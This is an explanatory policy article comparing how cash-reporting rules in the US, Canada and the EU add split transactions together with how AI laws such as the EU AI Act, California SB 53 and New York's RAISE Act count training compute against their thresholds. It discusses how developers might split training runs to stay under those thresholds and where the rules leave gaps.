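# Structuring below cash-reporting thresholds, and what it teaches about splitting AI training compute

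## Reporting thresholds for cash and for AI training

Structuring means arranging cash transactions to evade a report or record that the law requires. Typically, a person with more than $10,000 in cash deposits it at a US bank in several smaller sums, because the bank must report cash deposits over $10,000 to the government. Since 2023, lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have set similar thresholds for artificial intelligence (AI), under which a developer takes on legal duties once the computation used to train a model passes a set amount. A developer might try to split that computation as a depositor splits cash. Seferis and Fist (2026) call this compute structuring in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* and note its similarity to the financial practice. US banks and investigators have dealt with the cash version for decades. Whether their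 methods suit AI training depends on what each threshold measures and who measures it.

### Cash reports and the reason people split deposits

Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970 because tax and criminal investigators kept losing track of money when it was converted to cash or moved to a foreign account. The Act limits bank secrecy by requiring banks to keep records and to send the government reports that investigators can search later.

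The most mechanical of these is the currency transaction report (CTR), which a financial institution files on cash transactions of more than $10,000 by or for one person in one business day. The report identifies the person making the transaction, anyone on whose behalf that person is acting, the amount and the account. It goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that receives these reports and writes the rules for them. The institution files a CTR whether or not it suspects wrongdoing, so the report is not an accusation. A used-car dealer depositing an honest week's takings triggers one just as a drug trafficker does.

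A suspicious activity report (SAR) depends on judgement instead. The institution files one when it suspects a crime, whether or not the customer has crossed the CTR threshold. The 1996 rules that created the present SAR system required banks to report suspicious activity involving $5,000 or more. Bank staff describe in their own words what looked wrong, and they are not allowed to tell the customer about the report.

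A teller can apply a fixed threshold such as $10,000 without training in criminology, and a customer can know in advance where it lies. But a person with something to hide can also know exactly how much would trigger a report. Cash loses no value when it is divided, so $20,000 deposited in three parts buys as much as $20,000 deposited at once. Splitting only requires extra visits, and people with a strong reason to avoid a report will make them.

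US law defines structuring by its purpose. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), through which US bank supervisors coordinate their examinations, reproduces the definition in its manual for examiners. According to the manual's *Appendix G*, a person structures by conducting or attempting cash transactions "in any amount", at one or more institutions and on one or more days, to evade the CTR requirement. A person can therefore commit the offence without ever exceeding $10,000 at any one bank on a single day, the threshold above which the bank would have to file. When an organiser splits the transactions among several people or accounts, the practice is called smurfing.

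Under this definition, a pattern of deposits does not by itself prove structuring. FFIEC gives the example of a customer who deposits $9,900 on a Monday and another $9,900 on the Wednesday. Bank staff should not assume that the customer is structuring. They should review the account's history and what they know of the customer, and file a SAR if they find the activity suspicious. FFIEC lists structuring among the suspected crimes that institutions report most often in SARs, so a person who splits deposits to avoid a routine report may prompt a SAR that names him as a suspect.

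### Training compute as a measure

An AI model of the kind these laws address is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, which training gradually adjusts as the model processes data. For a language model, the data are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training compute is the total number of arithmetical operations in that process, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A FLOP is a single addition, multiplication or similar operation on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and very large values. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, whereas training compute is a total, which Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare to the distance a car has travelled.

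A developer can estimate this total before training begins. When a model processes one token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many again, four more. The sum is the figure of six operations per parameter that Seferis and Fist give for the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Multiplied by the number of tokens, it yields the standard estimate:

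C = 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, C = 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is a little under two-thirds of the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and about a sixteenth of the 10^26 FLOP threshold that US states have chosen.

The total can also be estimated from the hardware. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, an AI chip released in 2020, performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its rated speed. At that speed, the run in the example would take about 33,000 chip-weeks, and more in practice, since chips rarely sustain it. The developer knows the parameters and tokens, but the company that rents out the chips can see how many the customer used and for how long, so in principle an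 outsider can check the developer's figure without reading its code.

Lawmakers care about dangerous capability, but nobody can test for it in a model that does not yet exist. Heim and Koessler defend training compute as the best early substitute. They rely first on scaling laws, the observed pattern that models make smaller prediction errors when developers use more compute to train them. Smaller errors tend to go with greater capability, and a more capable model can do more damage if it is misused or fails. More compute also costs more, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that others can detect compute and deny access to it in ways they cannot with training data.

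The substitute is rough, as its defenders accept. Better algorithms reduce the compute that a given capability requires, so over time more capable models fall below a fixed threshold. Heim and Koessler also cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in compute. California's legislature likewise concedes in its statute's findings, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), that models behind the frontier may come to pose significant catastrophic risk. Heim and Koessler would therefore use the threshold as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, and leave the choice of safeguards to later tests. A CTR similarly draws attention to a transaction without deciding anything about it.

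### The compute thresholds in law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 set the first compute threshold to take effect, at 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (Pistillo et al.).

The European Union set its threshold ten times lower. Under *Article 51* of its AI Act, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and it classifies models with such capabilities as posing systemic risk. The article also lets the European Commission change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, estimated that training at that scale costs tens of millions of euros and noted that only a handful of companies were developing such models.

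Three US states have since set a threshold in law, all at 10^26 operations and in nearly the same words. California was first, when Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's summary, gives the threshold, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* outlines the duties. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026), and its present wording comes from *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026). Illinois's governor signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

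All three states call a model above the threshold a frontier model. They impose their heavier duties only on a "large frontier developer", one whose annual revenue, combined with its affiliates', exceeds $500 million.

| Law | Threshold | Status | Main duties above the threshold | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Duties apply since August 2025 | Notify the Commission; evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; secure the model and its infrastructure | Heim and Koessler |
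| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | In force since 1 January 2026 | Publish transparency reports; report critical safety incidents; large developers also publish a safety framework | Future of Privacy Forum |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | In force from 1 January 2027 | Publish a transparency report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours; large developers also publish a safety framework and regularly send the state summaries of risks from internal use | New York State Senate |
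| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 operations | Duties begin in stages from 2027 | Transparency and incident reports much as in New York; large developers also file a disclosure statement (from 2027), publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly independent audit (both from 2028) | Illinois General Assembly |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | Revoked in January 2025 | Notify the government of training under way or planned; report on the security of the model; share the results of adversarial tests | Heim and Koessler |

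In every row, the developer does its own counting and reporting. With cash, the bank files the CTR rather than the customer, and the bank has handled the notes and has no stake in hiding them. The compute laws have so far given no third party this reporting duty, although a cloud company that rents out chips would be the natural candidate. Illinois does require an outside audit, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires one. But only companies that already count as large frontier developers must hire an auditor, so a company that had hidden its total would have no auditor to find it.

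### Compute structuring, and the difference between a small total and a hidden one

Compute structuring means splitting or altering computing work for the purpose of avoiding a compute threshold. Seferis and Fist sort the possibilities into three categories:

- Jobs in sequence: the developer trains one model in successive jobs, each below the threshold and each starting from the partly trained model that the previous job produced.
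- Jobs in parallel: several accounts or cloud providers each carry out a share of the same training at the same time and exchange updates.
- Disguised jobs: the developer makes a training job look like other work, such as serving a finished model to users or simulating the weather.

Sequential jobs resemble a series of deposits on different days, and parallel jobs resemble smurfing. Disguised jobs fit the analogy less well. They are closest to mixing illicit cash with the takings of an honest business, which FFIEC treats as an alternative to structuring, since the money may then go through the bank in large sums with a plausible explanation. The compute term is therefore broader than the financial one, and a rule that only added jobs together would miss work that nobody had recognised as training.

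Splitting a training run, like making the two deposits of $9,900, does little by itself to prove an intent to avoid a threshold. All large training runs divide their work. In data parallelism, a common arrangement, many chips each hold a copy of the model, process different batches of data and pool their results. A developer may also spread a run over several sites because no single one has enough chips or electricity. The neutral term "split training run" covers any training of one model that is divided among several jobs, accounts, sites or companies, whatever the reason. A split training run is compute structuring if its purpose is to avoid the threshold.

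Someone who has $9,000 and deposits all of it obeys the reporting law. A developer that trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP also obeys the law, even if it chose that size to stay below the European threshold. Heim and Koessler consider this an advantage of compute thresholds because, for a given design and training method, a developer that cuts compute to avoid regulation generally ends up with a less capable and less risky model. Their argument does not apply to a developer that uses 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train one model but makes the work look like several unrelated jobs. That developer gives up little or no capability, and the regulator does not find out about a model the law was meant to cover.

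Compute differs from cash in one way that makes the rule-maker's job easier. Suppose a person has $12,000, deposits $9,000 to avoid a CTR and keeps the rest at home. Under the wording of the US definition, this may well be structuring, because the purpose was evasion and the amount does not matter. The depositor still has the other $3,000 and can spend it, whereas operations that a developer never performs add nothing to its model. Rule-makers can therefore ignore why a developer chose a smaller model and need only ensure that the recorded total matches the compute used to train it.

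## How cash transactions are added together

An aggregation rule lists the conditions under which a bank must treat separate cash transactions as one and compare their sum with the reporting threshold. Without this rule, a customer could deposit $9,000 at one counter and $9,000 at the next, and the bank would not have to file a CTR for either deposit.

### The US rule, element by element

Banks and most other US financial institutions add cash transactions together under 31 CFR 1010.313, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations. The government's online text, eCFR's *Aggregation*, has two short paragraphs, and most of the phrases in them each address a particular way of splitting a sum.

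When cash transactions are added together, a bank includes all its domestic branches, so deposits at different branches go into one total. It also includes any facility, "wherever located", that holds records of those branches' transactions, such as a processing centre abroad. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a chapter of the manual for examiners, states that management must ensure that the bank's systems or practices add up cash transactions throughout the bank.

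FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Reporting* (2003), a ruling in answer to a company's question, concerns a customer who gives $7,000 in cash to each of two agents of the same money transmitter on one day. Neither agent knows about the other payment, but the licensed company knows about both. FinCEN ruled that an institution includes its agents, so the company had to file a CTR on the combined $14,000.

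The bank adds together cash transactions that are "by or on behalf of any person". If three employees each deposit $4,000 for their employer, the employer's total is $12,000. The word "by" means that the bank also adds up the cash one courier carries for several owners.

Under FinCEN guidance from 2012, which FFIEC summarises, a bank presumes that separately incorporated businesses are independent persons even if one individual owns them all. The bank adds their cash together only if it finds that they do not operate independently. Typical evidence is that they share staff and an address, that one firm's account repeatedly pays another's expenses, or that business accounts pay the owner's personal bills. After that finding, the bank should combine their transactions from then on. The presumption means that someone who owns a restaurant and a laundry does not face reports based on the two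 businesses' combined cash. It also means that a bank can count one owner's cash separately for each business until somebody looks at how the businesses are run.

The bank keeps one total for cash in and another for cash out. A customer who deposits $6,000 and withdraws $6,000 on the same day does not exceed $10,000 on either total. A customer who deposits $12,000 and withdraws $5,000 has $12,000 of cash in, because the bank does not subtract the withdrawal. In the money transmitter's case, FinCEN therefore did not think it mattered whether the two payments went to one recipient or two, since the company had taken in $14,000 either way. The recipients mattered only for cash paid out, where one person collecting all $14,000 in cash would require a separate CTR. Each total includes many kinds of transaction. FFIEC lists ATM transactions, loan payments and money transfers paid for in cash, among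 others, so a $6,000 cash deposit and a $5,000 cash loan payment add up to $11,000 of cash in.

The total covers one business day, which for a bank is the day it routinely posts transactions to accounts, according to BankersOnline's *Bank Secrecy Basics, Part 6 Multiple Transactions*. Deposits made at night, over a weekend or on a holiday count on the next business day. If a shop deposits $4,000 through the night-deposit slot on Friday evening, another $4,000 the same way on Sunday and $3,000 at the counter on Monday, the bank counts $11,000 for Monday. But the bank does not add $9,000 deposited on Monday afternoon to $9,000 deposited on Tuesday morning, even though the deposits are less than 24 hours apart.

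The bank has to combine transactions only if it "has knowledge" that they are by or for the same person and exceed $10,000 together. It can gain that knowledge after the customer has left, by going through the day's records, because FFIEC gives it 15 calendar days to file. The rule for banks does not define knowledge, so it is unclear whether a bank "has knowledge" of information in its database that no one has read.

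The casino rule, 31 CFR 1021.313 (*Aggregation*), is more specific about knowledge. A casino has knowledge if any owner, officer, director or employee acting within the scope of the job has it. This includes knowledge from examining the books, logs and computer records that the casino keeps by law or in the ordinary course of business. Casinos add transactions together over the gaming day instead of the business day.

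The definition makes it hard for a casino to argue that it didn't know the total because the cashier on duty saw only one transaction. Read literally, though, it requires that some employee examined the records. A stricter rule would treat the casino as knowing everything in its records, whether or not anyone had read them. Bank supervisors address the same problem through internal controls. FFIEC suggests that a senior manager approve any staff action that overrides the aggregation system, and that the bank review reports of these overrides. A bank that deliberately avoided learning its customers' totals would therefore have trouble with its examiners, even if it had an argument for not filing a particular CTR.

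### Four ways to deposit $11,500

Suppose a company has $4,000, $4,500 and $3,000 in cash to deposit. Together these sums exceed the threshold by $1,500. Whether a bank must file a CTR depends on how the company deposits them.

| Deposits | Largest total under the rule | CTR? | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At three branches of one bank on one business day | $11,500 | Yes, if the bank knows | Knowledge |
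| At one bank on three business days | $4,500 | No | Period |
| At three banks on one business day | $4,500 | No | Institution |
| At one bank on one business day, but for three companies with one owner, each sending its own employee | $4,500 | No, unless the bank finds that the companies do not operate independently | Person |

No teller at the three branches sees more than $4,500. The bank can find the $11,500 total only if its records connect the deposits to the same company and a person or a program adds them up. This is easy when all the cash goes into one account, but harder when a customer uses cash to buy money orders at several branches, since those purchases don't have to go through an account.

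The bank would have no CTR to file for the three deposits if the company made them on separate business days, even with better records and the same teller recognising the customer each time. But if the company used the night-deposit slot on Saturday and Sunday and came to the counter on Monday, all three sums would count as Monday's deposits and the bank would have to report them.

With three banks, each bank can follow the rule and still see only its own part. Only the company, or someone who can combine the records of all three banks, can see the total. If the three counters had belonged to agents of one money transmitter that knew of the payments, the 2003 ruling would have required a report, even though the customer's conduct would have been the same.

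These gaps are only in the CTR rule. The structuring offence and the duty to file a SAR on it can cover transactions that the rule misses, but both depend on judging the depositor's purpose, and a shop that takes in $4,000 a day has an innocent reason to deposit that amount daily.

### Canada's 24-hour rule

Under Canada's 24-hour rule, two or more cash transactions that are each under 10,000 Canadian dollars count as one if they take place within 24 consecutive hours and total at least $10,000. According to the legal commentary *24-Hour Rule*, the same method applies to electronic funds transfers and casino payouts. Canada requires a report when the total is exactly $10,000, whereas a US bank files one only when the total is above 10,000 US dollars.

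A 24-hour period can start with any transaction or at a fixed hour each day. If it can start with any transaction, $9,000 on Monday afternoon and $9,000 on Tuesday morning are added together, which removes the overnight gap in the US rule. If the institution starts a new count at the same hour every day, the gap moves to that hour. Neither version would add together the three deposits on three days if the company left more than 24 hours between them.

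The Canadian rule also requires that the institution, or one of its employees or senior officers, actually know that the transactions are by or on behalf of the same person or entity. Although the rule is based on a number, it has needed much explanation. When FINTRAC, the Canadian agency that receives the reports, redrafted its guidance in 2023, it added sections on overlapping types of report and on when an institution must not aggregate, along with new worked scenarios.

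### The European test of linked transactions

The European Union uses a more open test for a somewhat different purpose. Its Anti-Money Laundering Regulation of 2024 applies from 10 July 2027, and Mondaq's *AMLR ahead AMLA holds first public hearings on draft RTS* advises firms to prepare for that date. The regulation's relevant thresholds determine when a firm must carry out customer due diligence, which includes identifying the customer and verifying their identity, rather than when it must file a report like the CTR.

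A firm must always carry out due diligence on a customer with whom it has a lasting business relationship. For an occasional transaction, meaning one outside any such relationship, the duty generally begins at €10,000, with lower limits for riskier kinds, including €3,000 for cash. A customer could stay under these limits by splitting a transaction, so the firm has to add linked transactions together. The Regulation defines linked transactions as two or more with an identical or similar origin, destination and purpose, or "other relevant characteristics", over "a specific period", but does not set the length of that period.

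The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) has the task of making this definition usable. AMLA's *Consultation Paper Draft Regulatory Technical Standards on criteria for business relationships* (2026), published in February, set out what firms must at least take into account:

- **Origin and destination:** whether the same person makes or receives the transactions. Firms also consider whether different customers are relatives, business partners or parts of one corporate group, act in concert, or use the same digital infrastructure, such as an internet address or a device.
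- **Purpose:** whether the transactions pay for the same purchase, for example in instalments.
- **Other characteristics:** whether money moves in a circle, transactions coincide or form a series, or the customer goes to several establishments or agents of the same firm.
- **Period:** whether the transactions fall within a short timeframe, which varies with the nature and size of the business. For currency exchange, money remittance and some crypto services, the draft substitutes a rolling month, meaning any one-month stretch whatever its starting date.

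Under the draft, meeting one of these criteria does not necessarily mean that transactions are linked, and transactions that meet none may still be linked. For many of the criteria, firms use only information that they have or should have, and need not question customers just to apply the test. For example, an exchange office would consider that several people came in together and seemed to be coordinating.

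Suppose that someone without an account changes €1,200 in cash at such an office on Monday, €1,300 on Wednesday and €1,000 on Friday. With a one-day window, the total would never exceed €1,300. Under AMLA's draft, the office would have to consider the three exchanges together because one person made them all within a month, and their €3,500 total is above the cash limit. The draft also counts three or more transactions in any 12 months towards finding a business relationship, which requires due diligence whatever the amounts.

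Adding transactions together only works if the office recognises Friday's customer as the person who came on Monday, but customers below the threshold generally don't have to identify themselves. The draft acknowledges this difficulty indirectly by noting that a firm's procedures for detecting linked transactions could include identifying and verifying the customer. Firms may therefore have to check the identity of the small customers the threshold was meant to exempt, in order to establish that their combined transactions fall below it.

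AMLA announced the final drafts of the standards on 1 October 2026 and has submitted them to the European Commission for adoption. AMLA proposes that the standards apply six months after they enter into force. Unless they enter into force by 10 January 2027, firms will have to start using the Regulation's definition before the standards on it apply.

### Certainty against ease of planning

The US rule is easy to automate. Once a bank has matched its records to the right person, it only has to add up that person's cash for the day, and an examiner can check the total. But the customer can also work out the total in advance. A threshold with a fixed window is in effect a limit on a rate. A customer can deposit $10,000 per business day at one bank, or $210,000 in a month of 21 business days, without triggering a CTR. If the same threshold applied to a rolling month, the customer could deposit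 only $10,000 a month without one.

Under an open test, the customer cannot make this calculation, because someone who waits a week, sends a cousin or goes to another branch cannot be sure that the firm will treat the transactions as separate. But the firm is not sure either. The EBF (2026), the European banks' federation, complained that AMLA's draft created "significant legal and operational uncertainty", and asked that the criteria serve as indicators of risk instead of automatic triggers. ABBL's *Public Consultation on draft Regulatory Technical Standards on criteria for business relationships* (2026), the Luxembourg bankers' association's reply to AMLA, reports that several stakeholders also found the criteria for a business relationship not precise or practical enough. Legal 500's *AMLA Finalises Three Regulatory Technical Standards* (2026) predicts that the final standards will leave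 each firm to justify its decisions, and that the real test will be what supervisors expect.

Banks benefit from rules that are cheap to follow, so their objections deserve some skepticism. The draft already stated that meeting a criterion has no automatic effect. But uncertainty weakens the test if firms resolve it differently. According to the National Law Review's *EU Anti-Money Laundering Authority Finalises Three Technical Standards on AML/CFT Requirements*, many firms now use their own methods to decide whether to add transactions together, and those methods vary significantly. A person who wants to split a sum can then look for the firm with the loosest method.

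AMLA's draft moves back towards a fixed rule where this problem seemed worst. It prescribes the rolling month for currency exchange and money remittance because supervisors had found higher risk and inconsistent practice there. A long window without a daily reset, plus open criteria for deciding whose transactions belong together, looks like the better compromise for a rule-maker who can define what to count but cannot foresee how people will divide it.

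### The four choices in an aggregation rule

Any aggregation rule has to determine whose transactions are added together, over what period, and across which institutions, as well as what an institution must know before the rule applies.

| Choice | US rule for banks | Canada's 24-hour rule | EU test, February 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose items? | Those by or on behalf of one person; companies with a common owner presumed separate | Those by or on behalf of one person or entity | Those of one person, or of customers with family, business or technical connections |
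| Over what period? | One business day | 24 consecutive hours | A short timeframe, or a rolling month in some sectors |
| Across which institutions? | One institution, with its domestic branches and agents | One reporting institution | One firm, with its establishments and agents |
| With what knowledge? | Knowledge, left undefined for banks; for casinos it includes what employees learn from records | Actual knowledge | For many criteria, information the firm has or should have |

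The three systems differ most in the period over which they add cash together and least in how they treat cash at different institutions. None of them requires a bank to count cash that a customer took to another bank, so no bank has to add together all the cash from the company with accounts at three banks.

Strengthening one part of the rule does not make up for a weakness in another. If Congress extended the US window to a month, the deposits on three days would be added together, but those at three banks would still be counted separately. If it instead required banks to count cash across the whole banking system, the requirement would have little effect until some bank or agency could see every bank's records and recognise the same customer in them.

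## How compute is added together

Banks add cash together by person, but this method does not work for compute. Ten deposits of $1,000 put $10,000 in the bank whoever makes them, whereas ten unrelated training runs of 10^24 FLOP produce ten models of 10^24 FLOP, not one model of 10^25. Training affects a model only by changing its weights, so operations used to train one model do nothing for another unless the developer reuses the resulting weights or outputs.

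The natural unit for adding up compute is everything that went into one model's weights. Counting by customer overstates the compute behind any one model. A company that trains ten small models for ten clients may use 10^25 FLOP in total, although none of its models comes near the European threshold. Counting by job understates the compute when a model is trained over several jobs. Four jobs of 3 × 10^24 FLOP in sequence produce a single model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, yet each job uses less than a third of the threshold.

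Counting compute per model settles two of the choices that cause trouble in cash rules. The count needs no daily or monthly window, since the effect of January's training is still in the weights in June, and it includes compute from every data centre and cloud account that contributed. Identity remains difficult, because whoever counts compute has to decide whether two sets of weights are one model, much as a bank has to decide whether two customers are one person.

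Developers often copy a model's weights and train the copies for different purposes. For example, a developer might train a base model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, then make one version for programming and one for medicine, each with 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP of further training. The developer has spent 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in total, but only 9.5 × 10^24 went into each version. If we count the compute that went into each set of weights, both versions fall below the European threshold. That seems right, because neither version benefits from the other's extra training.

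### What the European Union counts

Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act applies its threshold to the "cumulative" computation used to train a model. Under Recital 111, in the Act's explanatory preamble, this includes computation used for activities intended to enhance the model's capabilities before deployment. Its examples are pre-training (the long first phase, in which a model acquires general abilities), fine-tuning (further training on selected material), and synthetic data generation (using an AI model to produce training material).

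The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count training compute under the AI Act. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. As a general rule, developers should count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities, and the guidelines give examples of what to include and leave out.

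| Computation | Include it? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the weights | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public | Yes, even for samples the developer discards |
| Training other weights that the developer merges into the model or uses as its starting point | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluating the model or testing it for weaknesses | No |
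| Experiments that only taught the engineers something | No |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score the main model's answers | No |

If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100. Operations count equally at any numerical precision, so a developer cannot reduce its total by switching to shorter number formats.

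The most important exclusion is probably the one for distillation, in which a developer trains a model to imitate the outputs of a parent model, usually a larger one. The developer counts the operations used to generate those outputs, unless the outputs are public, but not the operations used to train the parent. A distilled model can therefore have a small compute total even though much of its ability comes from the parent's very large training run.

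The compute count does not restart when a developer trains its own model further. The Act holds the "provider" responsible, meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The European Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with its large pre-training run, and treats any later development by the provider or on its behalf as part of the same model, even after release. This includes training split into a series of jobs and training stages handed to a contractor. If several organisations train a model for a consortium, the provider is usually the consortium's coordinator, depending on the case.

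The broad idea of a lifecycle makes it harder to judge whether branches of a model should be counted together. The programming and medical versions both come from one pre-training run by one provider, so they might count as one model totaling 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. But the Commission's general rule includes only compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, so under that rule the versions would count as separate models at 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP each. Whether the provider must notify the Commission depends on which reading applies, and the guidelines do not work through a case like this.

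A provider has to estimate its total before the large pre-training run starts. If it expects to exceed 10^25 FLOP, it must notify the Commission within two weeks. If not, it keeps track of the total throughout the model's life. The estimate may be off by up to 30%, so a provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25. To catch honest errors, regulators would have to look at reported totals from about 7.7 × 10^24 upwards.

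The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even when its total training compute is below the threshold, if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a model with high-impact capabilities.

### When another company continues the training

The European Commission treats an unrelated company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. This criterion is only indicative, because the company's status ultimately depends on whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

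The rule exists because many European businesses adapt models but few build them. In The Stack's *Not sure if you’ve developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson said that a company making a small modification should not take on all of a provider's obligations. The limit is relative because processing the same additional data takes more compute on a larger model. Even so, a company modifying a model of 6 × 10^25 FLOP could add just under 2 × 10^25 FLOP, almost twice the Act's threshold, before meeting the criterion.

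If the modifier cannot know or estimate the original model's total compute, it compares its own compute with a third of a fixed threshold. That threshold is 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk. Otherwise it is 10^23 FLOP, the level above which the Commission generally regards a model that produces language, images or video as general-purpose.

The one-third rule leaves a gap around the systemic-risk threshold. Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and an unrelated company modifies it using another 2.5 × 10^24. The total is now 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold, but the modifier has used only 28% of the original compute and does not normally become a provider. The original maker's count stays at 9 × 10^24 because it neither did the extra training nor ordered it. Neither company has to meet the systemic-risk duties unless the Commission designates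 the model or finds that the modification changed it significantly.

One remedy would be to treat any company that takes a model's total compute past the threshold as its provider, whatever fraction it added. The rule would need a minimum amount, or a hobbyist who made a trivial change to a model just below the threshold could take on a frontier developer's duties. It should also add together successive modifications by the same company, because the guidelines refer to the compute used for "the modification" and leave unclear whether three separate ones count as one.

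### What California and New York count

California's SB 53 also adds up compute for each model. According to Orrick, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. In reinforcement learning, the developer adjusts the model's weights according to how well its attempts at tasks score. Developers have put a growing share of their compute into this stage, so a count that ended with pre-training would miss more of the total each year.

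SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a weaker rule. It would have counted fine-tuning of 3 × 10^25 operations or more, but only if the bill already covered the model being fine-tuned, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A developer could have started with a model below 10^26 operations and trained it past that figure without the bill applying. SB 53 closes this gap by including the later stages of training in the total.

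MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the first version of New York's threshold required both more than 10^26 operations and a compute cost of more than $100 million. As chips become cheaper, a model could use more than 10^26 operations but cost too little to meet that threshold. The final version has no cost test and matches California's definition of a covered model.

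New York may find it easier to fix its rule later, because the state's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules under the Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). California's legislators, by contrast, removed models below the compute threshold from SB 53 during drafting, along with a power for the Attorney General to make adjustments by regulation, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

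### One model, extended in two ways

The differences show up when different companies do the same training. If the opening section's model, trained with 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, gets another 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training, the total compute behind its weights is 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Law | The maker does the extra training | An unrelated company does it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The maker counts both stages, notifies the Commission and takes on the systemic-risk duties | The second company becomes a provider, and probably has to notify and take on the systemic-risk duties; the maker's duties do not change |
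| California SB 53 | No frontier duties, since the total is 11% of the threshold | No frontier duties |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | No frontier duties | No frontier duties |
| California and New York, with every figure ten times larger | The maker is a frontier developer | The model is a frontier model, but it is unclear whether the second company is a frontier developer |

In the European case, the maker must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the total will pass 10^25 FLOP. If it plans all the extra training in advance, it must give notice before the work begins. Until then it has only the ordinary duties of a general-purpose provider, such as documenting the model and having a copyright policy.

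The unrelated company has used 71% as much compute as the original model, which is over the one-third limit. Its documentation, copyright policy and summary of training data need to cover only the modification. It is less certain whether the company also takes on the systemic-risk duties, because the passage on modifiers in the European Commission's guidelines covers only original models that already had systemic risk. Under the annex to the guidelines, however, providers should include the compute used to produce any weights they start from. If that applies here, the company's total is 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP and it has to notify the Commission.

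The American laws become relevant only if every figure is ten times larger, which gives a total of 1.08 × 10^26. If the maker does all the training, it is clearly a frontier developer. If another company does the extra training, the model still counts as a frontier model, since the total includes the original run. But the Future of Privacy Forum points out that California's duties fall on whoever "trained or initiated the training" of the model, and the statute bases this on the computing power that person has used or intends to use. The second company has used only 4.5 × 10^25 itself. It could argue that it does not qualify, while a regulator could reply that the statute's count includes the original run. New York's borrowed definition raises the same doubt, and neither state has an equivalent of the one-third rule to settle it.

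For duties to pass with the weights from one company to another, the next developer also has to know how much compute has already gone into the model. The EU has a fallback for companies that modify a model without knowing this, but it determines only whether they become providers. To tell whether the modified model has passed 10^25 FLOP, they still need the original developer's figure or a good estimate of it.

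### Including compute by default

Lists of included and excluded techniques go out of date as developers change how they train. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose a more general test in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*. A developer would count any computation that directly updates the final model's weights, or that creates training inputs which depend on the model's current state. It may leave out other computation. They prepared the study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, but it does not represent the Commission's position.

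Erben and colleagues apply this to AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind trained by having it play the board game Go against itself. For each move, the program used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search through possible continuations. Updating the weights on the result took about 10^11 FLOP, less than one five-hundredth as much, so counting only the updates would leave out almost all the compute. They include the search because it produced training examples suited to the program at that moment, which would have been much less useful for training a different program.

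Their test sometimes gives a different answer from the Commission's. They would exclude the compute used to generate ordinary synthetic data because other developers could reuse the data, although they acknowledge that recital 111 lists synthetic data generation as something to count. The Commission counts that compute if the data is not public. Its version better prevents a developer from moving work out of the training run and into preparing private data.

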